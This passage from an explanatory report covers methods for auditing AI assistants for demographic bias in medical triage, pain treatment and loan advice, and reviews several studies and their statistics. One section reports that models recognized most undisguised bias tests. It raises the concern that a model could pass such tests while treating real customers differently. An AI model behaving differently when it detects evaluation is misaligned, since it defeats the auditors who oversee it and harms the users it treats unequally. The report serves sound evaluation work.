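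The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 concern just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the breakdown:

| Emergency | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only | Under-triaged, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
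| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The 52% under-triage rate averages two very different results, 88% for one emergency and 16% for the other. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. The test shows that the product could miss an emergency that was still developing. In the asthma case, its response mentioned a warning sign in the blood gases but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. Two scenarios are too few to show how often it misses emergencies in general.

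The required letter may also have affected the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the basic version of the same 60 vignettes, in several formats. In the original format, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses. When they could answer in their own words, the rate rose to 50%, but all of the under-triaged answers recommended same-day care. The four-level scale has no level for same-day care, so the graders counted it as 24 to 48 hours. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, requiring a letter made GPT-5.2 recommend emergency care less often. It recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but picked the emergency letter in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose one.

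The reference answers are also open to dispute, because doctors who agree on a panel may still disagree with a doctor outside it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician review 15 of the responses that were hardest to grade, and the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the original study's accepted range for only six.

A scoring quirk that affects every patient equally matters less for an audit of quality gaps than for the headline rate, because it mostly cancels out when the auditor compares two groups.

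### Why "no significant effect" is not a clean bill

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race. They tested for one using the 14 vignettes that the physicians had classed as clearly urgent or emergencies, which gave 112 responses for each race. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 16 of the white patients (14.3%) and 19 of the Black patients (17.0%).

The odds of under-triage were 16 to 96 for white patients and 19 to 93 for Black patients, so the simple odds ratio is 1.23. The researchers report 1.96 because their statistical model compares responses to the same vignette, which gives more weight to vignettes where the answer varied. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 7.53, so the data are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from about half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage that white patients have. As a difference in rates, the interval runs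 from about 8 fewer under-triaged Black patients in every 100 to 14 more.

This test could have missed a gap large enough to matter in a hospital. Its minimum detectable difference was about 14 points, on a simple calculation that treats the responses as independent. To have a good chance of detecting a true gap as small as the one observed, the researchers would have needed roughly 2,900 responses per group instead of 112.

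The useful sample was even smaller than 112. Of the 35 under-triaged responses, 28 came from the asthma scenario, where ChatGPT Health was wrong for nearly everyone. It almost never under-triaged anyone in the urgent vignettes. The patient's race could have made a visible difference mainly in one vignette, diabetic ketoacidosis with test results, where it under-triaged 4 of 8 Black patients and 1 of 8 white patients. Those three extra errors account for the whole difference between the groups. Chance would split five errors at least this unevenly about 28% of the time, so the result is no evidence of bias, but it is a good reason to run that vignette a few hundred more times.

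The researchers may also have weakened the test by labeling Black patients as Black but giving white patients no label, so they compared a stated race with an unstated one. Because they sent each message only once, they could not measure how often the answer changes when the message stays the same.

The data do not allow definitive conclusions about equity, as the paper's results section correctly says. Its discussion section nonetheless credits the product with "resistance to sociodemographic biases" and suggests that OpenAI may have added safeguards. A hospital that cited this study as proof that ChatGPT Health treats Black and white patients alike would be misusing it.

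The same experiment did detect a large effect. Among the vignettes with two acceptable levels, a misleading opinion from a friend or relative raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, with 240 responses on each side of the comparison.

### Audits that found differences

Mahmud Omar and colleagues, also at Mount Sinai, published a much larger audit in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six per model for each version of a case.

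Models more often recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI for wealthier patients and no further tests for poorer patients. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) summarizes the other results in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Models more often directed patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. For LGBTQIA+ subgroups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported them.

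The difference for Black patients is in the opposite direction from what most people would expect given the history of American medicine. This does not show that the models treated them better, because an unneeded urgent care visit takes time and money, and an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure the patient. The finding about scans is easier to interpret as worse care for poor patients, but some of the extra scans for wealthy patients may have been wasteful.

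In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied race and sex together. They took records of real emergency visits to a Boston hospital and rewrote each patient as a man and a woman from each of six racial groups, producing 2,280 versions. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 rated the urgency of each version on the five-level scale that most US emergency departments use, where 1 is the most urgent.

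GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap, 0.67 levels, between Native Hawaiian women (average 2.38) and white men (3.05). Claude 3 Sonnet rated women 0.27 levels more urgent than men. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences.

White men had the lowest priority in three of the seven models, tied with Asian men in one of them, so Lee and colleagues' own averages don't support their claim that white men were consistently the least prioritized group across all models. GPT-4o gave the lowest priority to American Indian patients of both sexes, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it to Black men, though the differences in Gemini may be due to chance. The study does show that several models changed their ratings with the label, in directions that varied from one model to the next. Lee and colleagues assume that the rating should not depend on race or sex, and they do not check the ratings against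 a correct answer.

Young and Matthews ran a larger test with records from the same hospital, using 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex and a matching first name. Five models changed the urgency level in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. These rates count changes in both directions, so they have the same weakness as the total share of unequal pairs in a housing test. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate, but it gave the woman the less urgent level only 0.92 times as often as the man. This works out at about 21% of pairs against 23%, a net gap of 2 points against men. Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer in only 11.7% of pairs, but it disadvantaged the woman 1.34 times as often as the man, a net gap of about the same size against women. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most lopsided, with more than two pairs that disadvantaged the woman for every one that disadvantaged the man.

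DeepSeek would often have given a woman a different urgency rating if she had been a man, but an audit that only compared outcomes by group would have missed this. When the researchers checked the ratings against whether the hospital later admitted the patient, the ratings were almost equally well calibrated for men and women.

Deleting the name, age and sex from the request cut Gemini's rate of changed answers from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same rate as when it received an identical request twice. But age matters in an emergency, and when the researchers restored the age but not the name or sex, DeepSeek again disadvantaged women more often than men, by a ratio of 1.25.

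The two studies got different results for one popular remedy, telling the model to reason step by step. In Lee and colleagues' test, this cut GPT-4o-mini's gap between white men and Native Hawaiian women from two-thirds of a level to about a fifth. In Young and Matthews' test, it raised the rate of changed answers in four of five models and lowered all five models' agreement with the hospital's nurses. The results may differ partly because reasoning adds random variation, which changes more answers without necessarily widening the average gap.

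### The pain audit

Pain treatment is a natural place to look for racial bias because doctors have no instrument for measuring pain, and many studies have found that US clinicians treat it less in Black and Hispanic patients than in white ones. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) tested whether models do the same.

The researchers' main evidence comes from 50 cases written by a clinical expert, such as one about a patient recovering from surgery. Each patient was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. Some requests stated the patient's race or ethnicity and gender, and others only implied them with a name. The researchers asked each model for a pain rating from 0 to 10, then whether to offer an opioid and at which of two doses. They also used six cases of their own. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations,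 because some models ran with reasoning both on and off, and collected 58,080 responses.

The researchers compared each identity with a white man on the same case, making 1,386 comparisons. No difference was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When they corrected within each configuration instead, six differences remained significant, all favoring Black patients. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

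Unlike the race result for ChatGPT Health, this null result puts tight limits on how large an undetected difference could be, at least for pain ratings. On the 50 expert cases, 237 of 238 differences in rating were shown to be smaller than a quarter of a point. A change generally has to be about two points to matter to patients with chronic pain, so an undetected gap in these ratings would be trivial.

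The results for opioid decisions are less certain. Most gaps were demonstrably below 10 points, but covering all of them would require a margin of 16 points. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the expert cases offered opioids to white men at least 95% of the time, so they had almost no room to favor another group, though they could have disadvantaged one. On the researchers' own six cases, the data could not rule out gaps of about 20 points.

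Two details show how such an audit can go wrong. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. An audit built on those cases would have found no bias in those two models, because they were not assessing the pain themselves. In the next experiment, Gemma 3 seemed to rate nearly every group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Most of that difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker, and it almost disappeared when the comparison was with the other, Todd Walsh.

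Recommendations varied much more between models than between patients. One model recommended the higher opioid dose for white men in 6% of responses and another in 93%. Two copies of the same Gemma model, one on a local computer and one at a commercial provider, differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they recommended the higher dose. Passing an audit with one copy therefore does not show that the other would pass. A hospital's choice of model and software could change a patient's treatment far more than any identity label in this test did.

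### Why the audits disagree

As in the financial audits, the age of the models may explain part of the disagreement, but the task seems to matter at least as much. The two models without significant gaps in Lee and colleagues' study were among the newest they tested. But Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, also showed no bias in the pain audit. Young and Matthews also cite an earlier pain study by another group, in which GPT-4 and an early Gemini treated patients of different races and sexes alike.

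Some recent audits have also found differences. In March 2026, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues showed 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models changed their recommendations when the request stated a race and sex (*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, 2026).

The largest effect they report for treatment, though, was 0.05 of a step on a five-step scale of invasiveness, for Hispanic patients in GPT-5.4. With 25,380 responses, even a shift this small can be statistically significant. The pain audit analyzed results by case rather than by response and corrected for many more comparisons, so differences of 0.1 on its 0-to-10 scale were usually not statistically significant. Two audits can therefore reach opposite conclusions about gaps that are both negligible. But the difference of two-thirds of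 a level in GPT-4o-mini and the sixfold difference in mental health referrals are too large to dismiss this way.

The choice of identities explains more of the difference between the audits. The pain audit varied only race and sex. Omar and colleagues also varied income, housing and sexuality, and the largest effect known from their study concerns sexuality. Other triage research also found effects for characteristics that the pain audit did not vary. Young and Matthews describe an audit by Jarrett and colleagues that used patients' later outcomes as its reference. Psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), one model changed its urgency rating in 26% of cases when the record noted active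 substance use, compared with 13% when it noted that there was none.

Developers probably test for racial bias more than for bias against homeless people. It is also harder to train a model to ignore homelessness, because homelessness is sometimes medically relevant.

An audit's result also depends on the cases it uses. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, gave ten model configurations both clear and ambiguous patient descriptions. When the signs of anorexia were unmistakable, the models diagnosed it almost every time, whoever the patient was. When the description was ambiguous, the odds that a model would diagnose depression instead were six times as high for Black patients as for white patients, and more than nine times as high for Latino patients. These odds ratios are larger than the corresponding ratios of diagnosis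 rates. If the models had diagnosed depression in 20% of white patients, six times the odds would mean about 60% of Black patients, or three times as many. That is still a very large gap, and it is hard to attribute to old models because the researchers wrote the cases in late 2025.

This result shows a weakness in comparing a model's advice with a reference answer, the method that makes medicine attractive to auditors. Doctors agree on a reference answer most easily when a case is clear, but clear cases leave little room for the patient's identity to affect a model's answer. In the pain audit, the case explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in pain ratings. An auditor who keeps only clear cases may therefore miss a gap between groups, as a test of lenders can if it uses only well-qualified customers. The physicians in the ChatGPT Health study partly solved this by accepting two adjacent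 urgency levels for a borderline case. An auditor can then check whether one group gets the less urgent level more often, even though neither answer is wrong.

The audits disagree more because they tested different tasks and patient identities than because they tested models of different ages. On race alone, their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Omar and colleagues' study and the pain audit, the clearest racial difference was that models recommended more care for Black patients. None of these audits has shown that a current model systematically under-triages Black patients, but the only one that tested a live consumer product was too small to rule it out. The evidence of bias in some models is stronger for women, and stronger still for patients whose records mention homelessness, addiction or mental illness.

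### When a difference is clinically justified

Good triage advice sometimes depends on a patient's age or sex. Age changes the likely causes of chest pain, for example. Abdominal pain in a woman of 25 could be a sign of a pregnancy outside the womb, which can kill within hours, so an assistant that gave her the same advice as a man would be dangerous. Young and Matthews therefore excluded obstetric cases from their triage audit and left 22 other sex-linked cases out of the paired comparison.

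A patient's circumstances can matter in the same way. "Monitor at home" is poor advice for a homeless patient, and a history of addiction is relevant to an opioid prescription, but neither circumstance makes a heart attack less urgent.

A difference in advice is justified if the trait changes the patient's own risk or which treatments are safe and practical, the evidence for this applies to the complaint at hand, and the advice changes in the direction the evidence supports. One study that Young and Matthews cite found that among patients under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack, women died in the hospital more than twice as often as men. If sex affects an assistant's advice about a young woman's chest pain at all, this is a reason for more urgency, so telling her to wait longer than a man cannot be justified as medical tailoring.

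Group averages are weaker grounds for giving patients different advice. If depression is more common among gay patients than among straight ones, that might justify a question about mood, but it would not justify referring a gay man with a broken wrist for a psychiatric assessment.

Race is the hardest attribute to deal with, because it sometimes stands in for something a doctor could measure directly. One of the six cases that Young and Matthews wrote concerned sickle cell disease, which in the United States mostly affects Black people. Race might help a doctor suspect the disease before a blood test, but once the diagnosis is in the record, as it was in that case, race adds nothing to an estimate of the patient's pain. The researchers reran part of their analysis without the sickle cell case and reached the same conclusions.

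An auditor can settle most of these questions before the test by having the doctors set a reference answer for each version of a case, with the patient's identity visible to them. If they choose the emergency department for the 25-year-old woman and a next-day appointment for the man, an assistant that does the same has made no error. If they choose the same level for both, any consistent difference in the assistant's advice is a quality gap. The doctors should record their reasons, because they may share the bias the audit is meant to detect.

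Some unjustified differences are still lawful, such as fewer scans for poor patients who need them, because section 1557 does not cover income.

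## Designing a test whose result can be trusted

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the lender's assistant gives worse refinancing advice to customers like Rosa than to customers like Claire. The auditor has to decide how to signal who the customer is, how to ask the question, how to score the answers and how many requests to send. A poor choice in any of these can make the test show a gap that no real customer would experience, or miss one that many do.

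### The cue

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues measured how much the results of a bias test depend on the cue used to signal a user's race or gender. They expanded 501 requests for advice about symptoms, salaries and legal rights to 14,440 by varying details such as the city. They then signaled race and gender in four ways: a first name, a stated identity, an earlier conversation by a real person from the group, or (for race only) African American dialect. Three models, including GPT-5.2, answered 14.8 million prompts in total. The right answer never depended on race or gender, so the researchers counted any difference between groups as bias.

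They treated each pairing of a model with a type of advice as a separate audit, nine in all, and used the direction most cues pointed in as the reference. A single cue disagreed with that reference in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender. In eight of the nine audits, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions by more than chance would explain. For example, when GPT-5.2 answered legal questions, it told Black users that the law was on their side 0.96 times as often as it told white users under one cue, and 1.02 times as often under another.

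Most of these gaps are small. The ratios for race all lay between 0.92 and 1.08, so many of the conflicts are about the direction of a difference that a customer would hardly notice. Most of the cues could also be wrong. But an auditor who has tried only one cue cannot say with confidence which group a small gap favors.

Tests that use different cues give different results partly because some cues are much clearer than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.3% of requests that stated their race and 9.7% of requests written in dialect. With first names it succeeded in 8.6% to 35.6% of requests, depending on the list of names, and with earlier conversations it almost never did. If a test based on first names finds no gap, the model may not have inferred the users' race.

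Cues also change a request in ways that have nothing to do with identity. The earlier conversations made a request four to seven times longer, and dialect changes its grammar. One small model, OLMo2-7B, never predicted that a dialect speaker was Black, yet dialect shifted its answers more than it shifted the other two models' answers. OLMo2-7B was apparently reacting to the wording, which would make disparate treatment harder to prove.

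*Dialect vs Demographics* found that two cues can produce very different results. Users who said they were Black were refused more often, while requests in dialect were almost never refused. However, the study represented dialect with a single slangy sentence placed before every task, so the result may reflect that sentence more than how people write. Tonneau and colleagues translated the whole request and had a native speaker check all 546 component phrases, two of which needed correction.

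Names have a similar problem because they also suggest age, class and often religion. One list of white men's names in the 14.8-million-prompt study includes Binyomin and Stryker, while another has Greg and Todd. If an auditor uses only one name per group, they can send more requests, but they will only measure those two names more precisely. The pain audit nearly went wrong this way, when one white man's name produced most of an apparent gap. With ten or more names per group, the auditor can leave out each name in turn and check whether the gap remains.

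A simple way to check whether the model picks up the cues in a test is to ask it, in a separate conversation, who it thinks the customer is. Gaebler and colleagues did this in their hiring experiment, where names were not the only cue, and the models' guesses usually matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. For a lender's assistant, sensible cues would be the name that the lender's software passes to the model and the way real customers write. The auditor should report the result for each cue separately, since gaps in opposite directions could cancel out in an average.

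### The question

The form of the question can also affect an audit's result. In an earlier study of charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that models favored minority applicants when they rated applications one at a time but penalized some of them when they ranked several side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They presented each of 12 invented files per field under 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated files from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked files in groups of four. The study sent the models 40,726 requests.

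The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The result closest to a gap was in the ratings, where Black applicants scored about 0.05 points higher than white applicants in both hiring and lending.

The order of the files mattered about as much as any demographic trait. Being listed first raised a file's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest demographic effect was 0.049, though the data are too imprecise to show that the order effect is larger. An auditor of advice can avoid this problem by giving each customer a separate conversation. If the assistant must choose among several loans, the auditor should list them in the same order for both customers and change that order from one scenario to the next.

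Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a false gap in their own work. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to do much worse. This happened because the schedule for this part of the study had paired Black names with weaker files, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the files with white names. The effect disappeared when they compared groups on the same files. Every scenario therefore has to be tested with every group, including in the side tests.

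### When the model recognizes the test

A model that has learned to be careful in obvious bias tests could pass one and still treat real customers differently. In the undisguised rankings, where only the name differed, the models ranked the four files equally every time. They also did so when only a hobby or neighborhood differed. These ties do not show whether the models were hiding a preference or had none.

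Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the models had noticed they were being tested by showing them the earlier requests and asking what the requests were for. The models described 89% of the undisguised comparisons as tests of fairness or bias when answering in their own words, and 100% when answering a multiple-choice question.

The researchers disguised other rankings by mixing strong and weak files and rotating the racial groups evenly through every level of quality and every position. No single list looked like a comparison of races, but the researchers could compare the groups across the full set. When asked an open question, the models described only 2% of these lists as bias tests. When given multiple choice, they picked that option for 70% of the lists, but also for 74% of control lists with no demographic contrast. The multiple-choice question had suggested the answer, so an auditor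 should ask an open question.

When the models received one file at a time, their responses never mentioned unprompted that it was a bias test. This is another reason to give each customer a separate conversation. A stated identity is probably easier to spot than a name, so an audit that relies on it leaves more doubt about whether the model recognized the test.

### Planted disparities and what a null result leaves open

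An audit may find no gap because it was unable to detect one. To check, the auditor can add a *planted disparity*, a gap of known size, and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in their triage rankings. Their analysis estimated the disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and the one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated the disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with confidence intervals that included zero, so it could not reliably detect gaps that small.

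Adding an artificial gap to the data tests only the statistical analysis. An auditor with a private copy of the lender's assistant could test the whole process by instructing the copy to leave out the break-even time for one in ten customers with certain names. If human scoring and statistical analysis of the copy's answers then reveal no gap, the audit is too weak to clear the real product.

The null result is narrow, even though it rests on 40,726 requests. Names were the only cue, each field had 12 files, and the models mostly ran without step-by-step reasoning and replied with bare numbers. They judged applicants and gave no advice. The minimum detectable differences were 0.13 of a position in the lending rankings and 0.23 in the triage rankings. The largest penalty in Lukk's rankings was 0.067, so the study could have missed a penalty of that size in either field.

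### Scoring the advice

Before comparing the advice two customers received, the auditor needs to score each answer. If the advice has a clear financial result, the score can be in dollars. In triage, it can be the difference between the assistant's urgency level and the one doctors chose. Most other advice needs a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains.

An answer to Claire and Rosa's question might pass if it gives the monthly saving to within $10, gives the 30-month break-even time and makes a recommendation that fits the facts. The auditor should fix these requirements before reading any answers. Software then removes names and other traces of the customer's identity and shuffles the answers, and two mortgage advisers mark every answer independently. This will not always hide who the customer is, because an assistant may reply in her dialect or mention her background. The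 auditor should report how often the two advisers agreed before they discussed their differences.

The scenarios need review too. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, set out a protocol for testing how models treat different communities, starting with Iraq. When they reviewed their first 58 test items, 24 of the 25 groups failed at least one check. Some requests revealed what the test would measure. In others, swapping a word broke the grammar, so the two versions differed in more than the intended trait.

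Expert time is expensive, so many auditors now use another language model as the grader. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists features that can bias such a grader, including length, tone, references to authorities and the apparent identity of the author. A preference for length could hide the problem in Rosa's case, because three paragraphs of caveats might score higher than a short answer with the right number.

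A grader can also create a false gap. Suppose 90% of the answers to each customer are good, and the grader wrongly fails 3% of the good answers to Claire and 8% of the good answers to Rosa. The audit would then report a false gap of 4.5 percentage points.

The grader's explanations may not reveal this bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels giving an author's age swayed models' judgments of pieces of writing, but in one of the two sets of texts, none of the six models mentioned age in its reasons. Gender labels had almost no effect. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference in scores between inputs that differ only in irrelevant surface features. A better check, based on that definition, is to give the grader the same answer twice, once as a reply to Claire and once as a reply to Rosa, and compare the scores.

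Alseelawi and Aljumaily exclude model graders from all scoring that involves value judgments in their pilot, partly because a grader trained on text similar to the tested model's may overlook the same problems. That rule is reasonable for contested questions of religion or history. For a mortgage rubric that includes numbers, a model could score the answers first if human experts then rescored a random sample from each customer group without knowing who the customer was or what score the model gave. The auditor would then compare the grader's error rates between groups.

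### The noise floor

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured a clinical assistant's noise floor, the rate at which its decisions differ between identical runs, by running it ten times on each of 16 invented cases. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was 2.2% for whether to send the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the average noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear relation to size or developer. An auditor therefore has to measure the noise floor on the product under test, separately for each kind of advice.

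Setting the model's randomness to zero does not always help. In the same study, this removed all disagreement in three of four models on the researchers' own computer, but repeated answers from a model at a commercial provider still disagreed 2.3% of the time. Removing randomness can also change what the audit measures. If changing a customer's name lowers the chance of a good recommendation from 51% to 49%, a product with normal randomness treats the two customers almost alike. With randomness at zero, the same model could always give the good recommendation to one customer and never to the other.

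It might seem enough to check whether answers change more often between customers than between repeats. The algebra shows why this is a weak test. In a given scenario, let p be the chance that the answer to customer A passes and q the chance that the answer to customer B passes. The chance that one passes and the other fails is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part before the plus sign on the right is the average of the two customers' noise floors. A gap between the customers raises the rate of disagreement above that average only by the square of the gap. A gap of 6 percentage points adds 0.06², or 0.36 percentage points, which few audits could detect. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, a rate of change no higher than the noise floor is therefore not evidence of fairness. The auditor also has to count how often each customer does worse.

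### A worked example

The auditor writes 500 refinancing scenarios with different balances, rates, incomes and plans. The auditor sends each one to the assistant twice, once from customer A, with a name like Claire's, and once from customer B, with a name like Rosa's. The mortgage advisers then mark the answers.

| | B's answer passes | B's answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer passes | 360 | 60 |
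| A's answer fails | 30 | 50 |

Customer B gets a failing answer in 110 scenarios (22%) and customer A in 80 (16%), so the gap is 6 points. The standard test for paired results like these is McNemar's test. It uses only the 90 scenarios in which one answer passed and the other failed, because the other 410 contain no information about which customer the assistant treats better. The statistic is

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

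Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. If the assistant treated both customers alike, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur about twice in 1,000 audits. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 2.3 to 9.7 points.

Suppose the auditor sends customer A's requests a second time, and 90 scenarios (18%) pass one time and fail the other. The same number changed between A and B, so anyone who compared only these totals would conclude that the name made no difference.

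But when both requests come from the same customer, which one fails is random, so the 90 scenarios should split about 45 to 45. A noise floor of 18% can explain why 90 pairs disagreed, but not why customer B got the failing answer in twice as many of them as customer A. The net gap in housing tests is based on the same reasoning.

McNemar's test can still miss gaps that cancel out. If the assistant gave B worse advice about small loans and A worse advice about large ones, the overall results might show no difference. The auditor should plan to break down the results by loan size and by strength of finances, which also addresses Heckman and Siegelman's concern about testing at only one level of qualification.

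### How many scenarios

The auditor can work out the number of scenarios before starting:

n = (1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − Δ²))² / Δ²

Here Δ is the gap the test should be able to detect, and ψ is the share of scenarios in which one customer's answer passes and the other's fails. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a gap of size Δ, at 80%. If only customer B's answer fails in 12% of scenarios and only customer A's fails in 6%, ψ is 0.18, Δ is 0.06 and n is about 390.

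| Only B fails | Only A fails | Gap | Scenarios for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1% | 6 points | 170 |
| 12% | 6% | 6 points | 390 |
| 23% | 17% | 6 points | 870 |
| 10.5% | 7.5% | 3 points | 1,570 |

The same 6-point gap takes five times as many scenarios to detect when the assistant's answers are very inconsistent. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of scenarios needed. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) notes more generally that the power of this test depends on the gap and on how the disagreeing pairs split, and therefore on how many there are. The auditor can estimate ψ, the share of pairs that disagree, from a pilot without looking at which customer did worse.

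A paired design still needs far fewer test items than sending different scenarios to each group. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models, and the paired test typically needed less than half as many.

If the budget fixes the number of scenarios, the auditor can turn the calculation around. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which audits tests of video models, uses an approximation that works here too:

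minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(ψ / n)

With ψ at 0.18, this comes to 5.3 points for 500 scenarios and 17 points for 50. An audit with 50 scenarios could easily miss the gap in this example.

### Why repeats cannot replace new scenarios

Sending each of 25 scenario pairs 20 times produces 500 pairs of answers, but they provide much less evidence than 500 pairs from different scenarios. An auditor may be tempted to repeat scenarios anyway, because requests are cheap, while writing realistic scenarios and paying experts to check them costs far more. In their pain audit, Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for about 37,000 answers from commercial providers.

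The 20 pairs from one scenario all involve the same loan and the same wording. If something about that scenario leads the assistant to treat B worse, it will tend to do so all 20 times, and the auditor cannot tell whether it would happen with other loans. For k scenarios with m pairs each, the effective number of pairs is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results from the same scenario. Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan for a value of 0.3. At that value, the 500 pairs are worth about 75 independent ones, and the minimum detectable difference rises from 5.3 points to about 14. Further repeats hardly help. Even with a million of them, 25 scenarios could never be worth more than 25/0.3, or about 83, independent pairs.

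The same limit applied to the six cases that Young and Matthews wrote themselves. When they treated the case as the unit of analysis, six cases could not produce a p-value below 0.031, no matter how many times each case was repeated. That is too large to be significant after correcting for seven comparisons.

Studies outside discrimination testing also find that the choice of question matters more than chance variation between repeated answers. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) asked three models 250 questions, five times each, and counted the brands they recommended. Differences between combinations of model and question accounted for 83.8% of the variation, and differences between repeats for 16.2%. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Asking ten times as many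 questions, with one answer each, would cut it to about 4.2 points.

The new scenarios have to differ in substance. Tonneau and colleagues made their 4,440 health requests by combining 185 descriptions of symptoms with 24 ways of asking whether to see a doctor, so 185 is the better count for judging how far the results generalize. When an audit mixes scenarios, names and repeats, a statistical model can estimate how much each contributes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains how to do this for AI tests.

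Repeats are the right way to measure the noise floor. They also suit a question about a single scenario, such as the diabetes vignette in the ChatGPT Health test.

### Many comparisons

An auditor who tests several groups, products and cues soon has 20 comparisons. If the assistant treats everyone alike and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

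Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, so it suits a first screening that a second test will follow. Holm's procedure is the better choice for a regulator about to accuse a lender.

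The p-value of 0.002 in the worked example would just pass Holm's strictest threshold for 20 comparisons (0.0025). But an auditor would need about 740 scenarios instead of 390 for 80% power at that threshold.

Searching for many biases at once makes small ones harder to detect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) typically tested 30 to 190 possible biases in each model, so it needed a significance threshold of about 0.001. Even with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, the minimum detectable difference was 4 to 5 points, while the reported biases averaged 3.4 points. Gaps that small pass such a strict threshold mainly when chance makes them look larger, so some of the reported sizes are probably too high. An auditor who finds a gap in a wide search should measure it again on new scenarios.

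These corrections work only if the auditor chooses the comparisons before seeing the results. Alseelawi and Aljumaily published their hypotheses, exclusion rules and analysis plan before running any model. The analysis software can also change a result. Young and Matthews noticed that one corrected p-value had fallen from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim runs, crossing the 5% threshold, although the underlying data had not changed. Their program drew random numbers for all the comparisons from one shared sequence, so adding another model altered the earlier results. They gave each comparison its own sequence and disclosed the change.

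### Showing that a gap is small

A lender often wants an audit to show that its assistant has no gap, but a nonsignificant result does not show this. An *equivalence test* checks whether the gap is smaller than a margin the auditor set in advance. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

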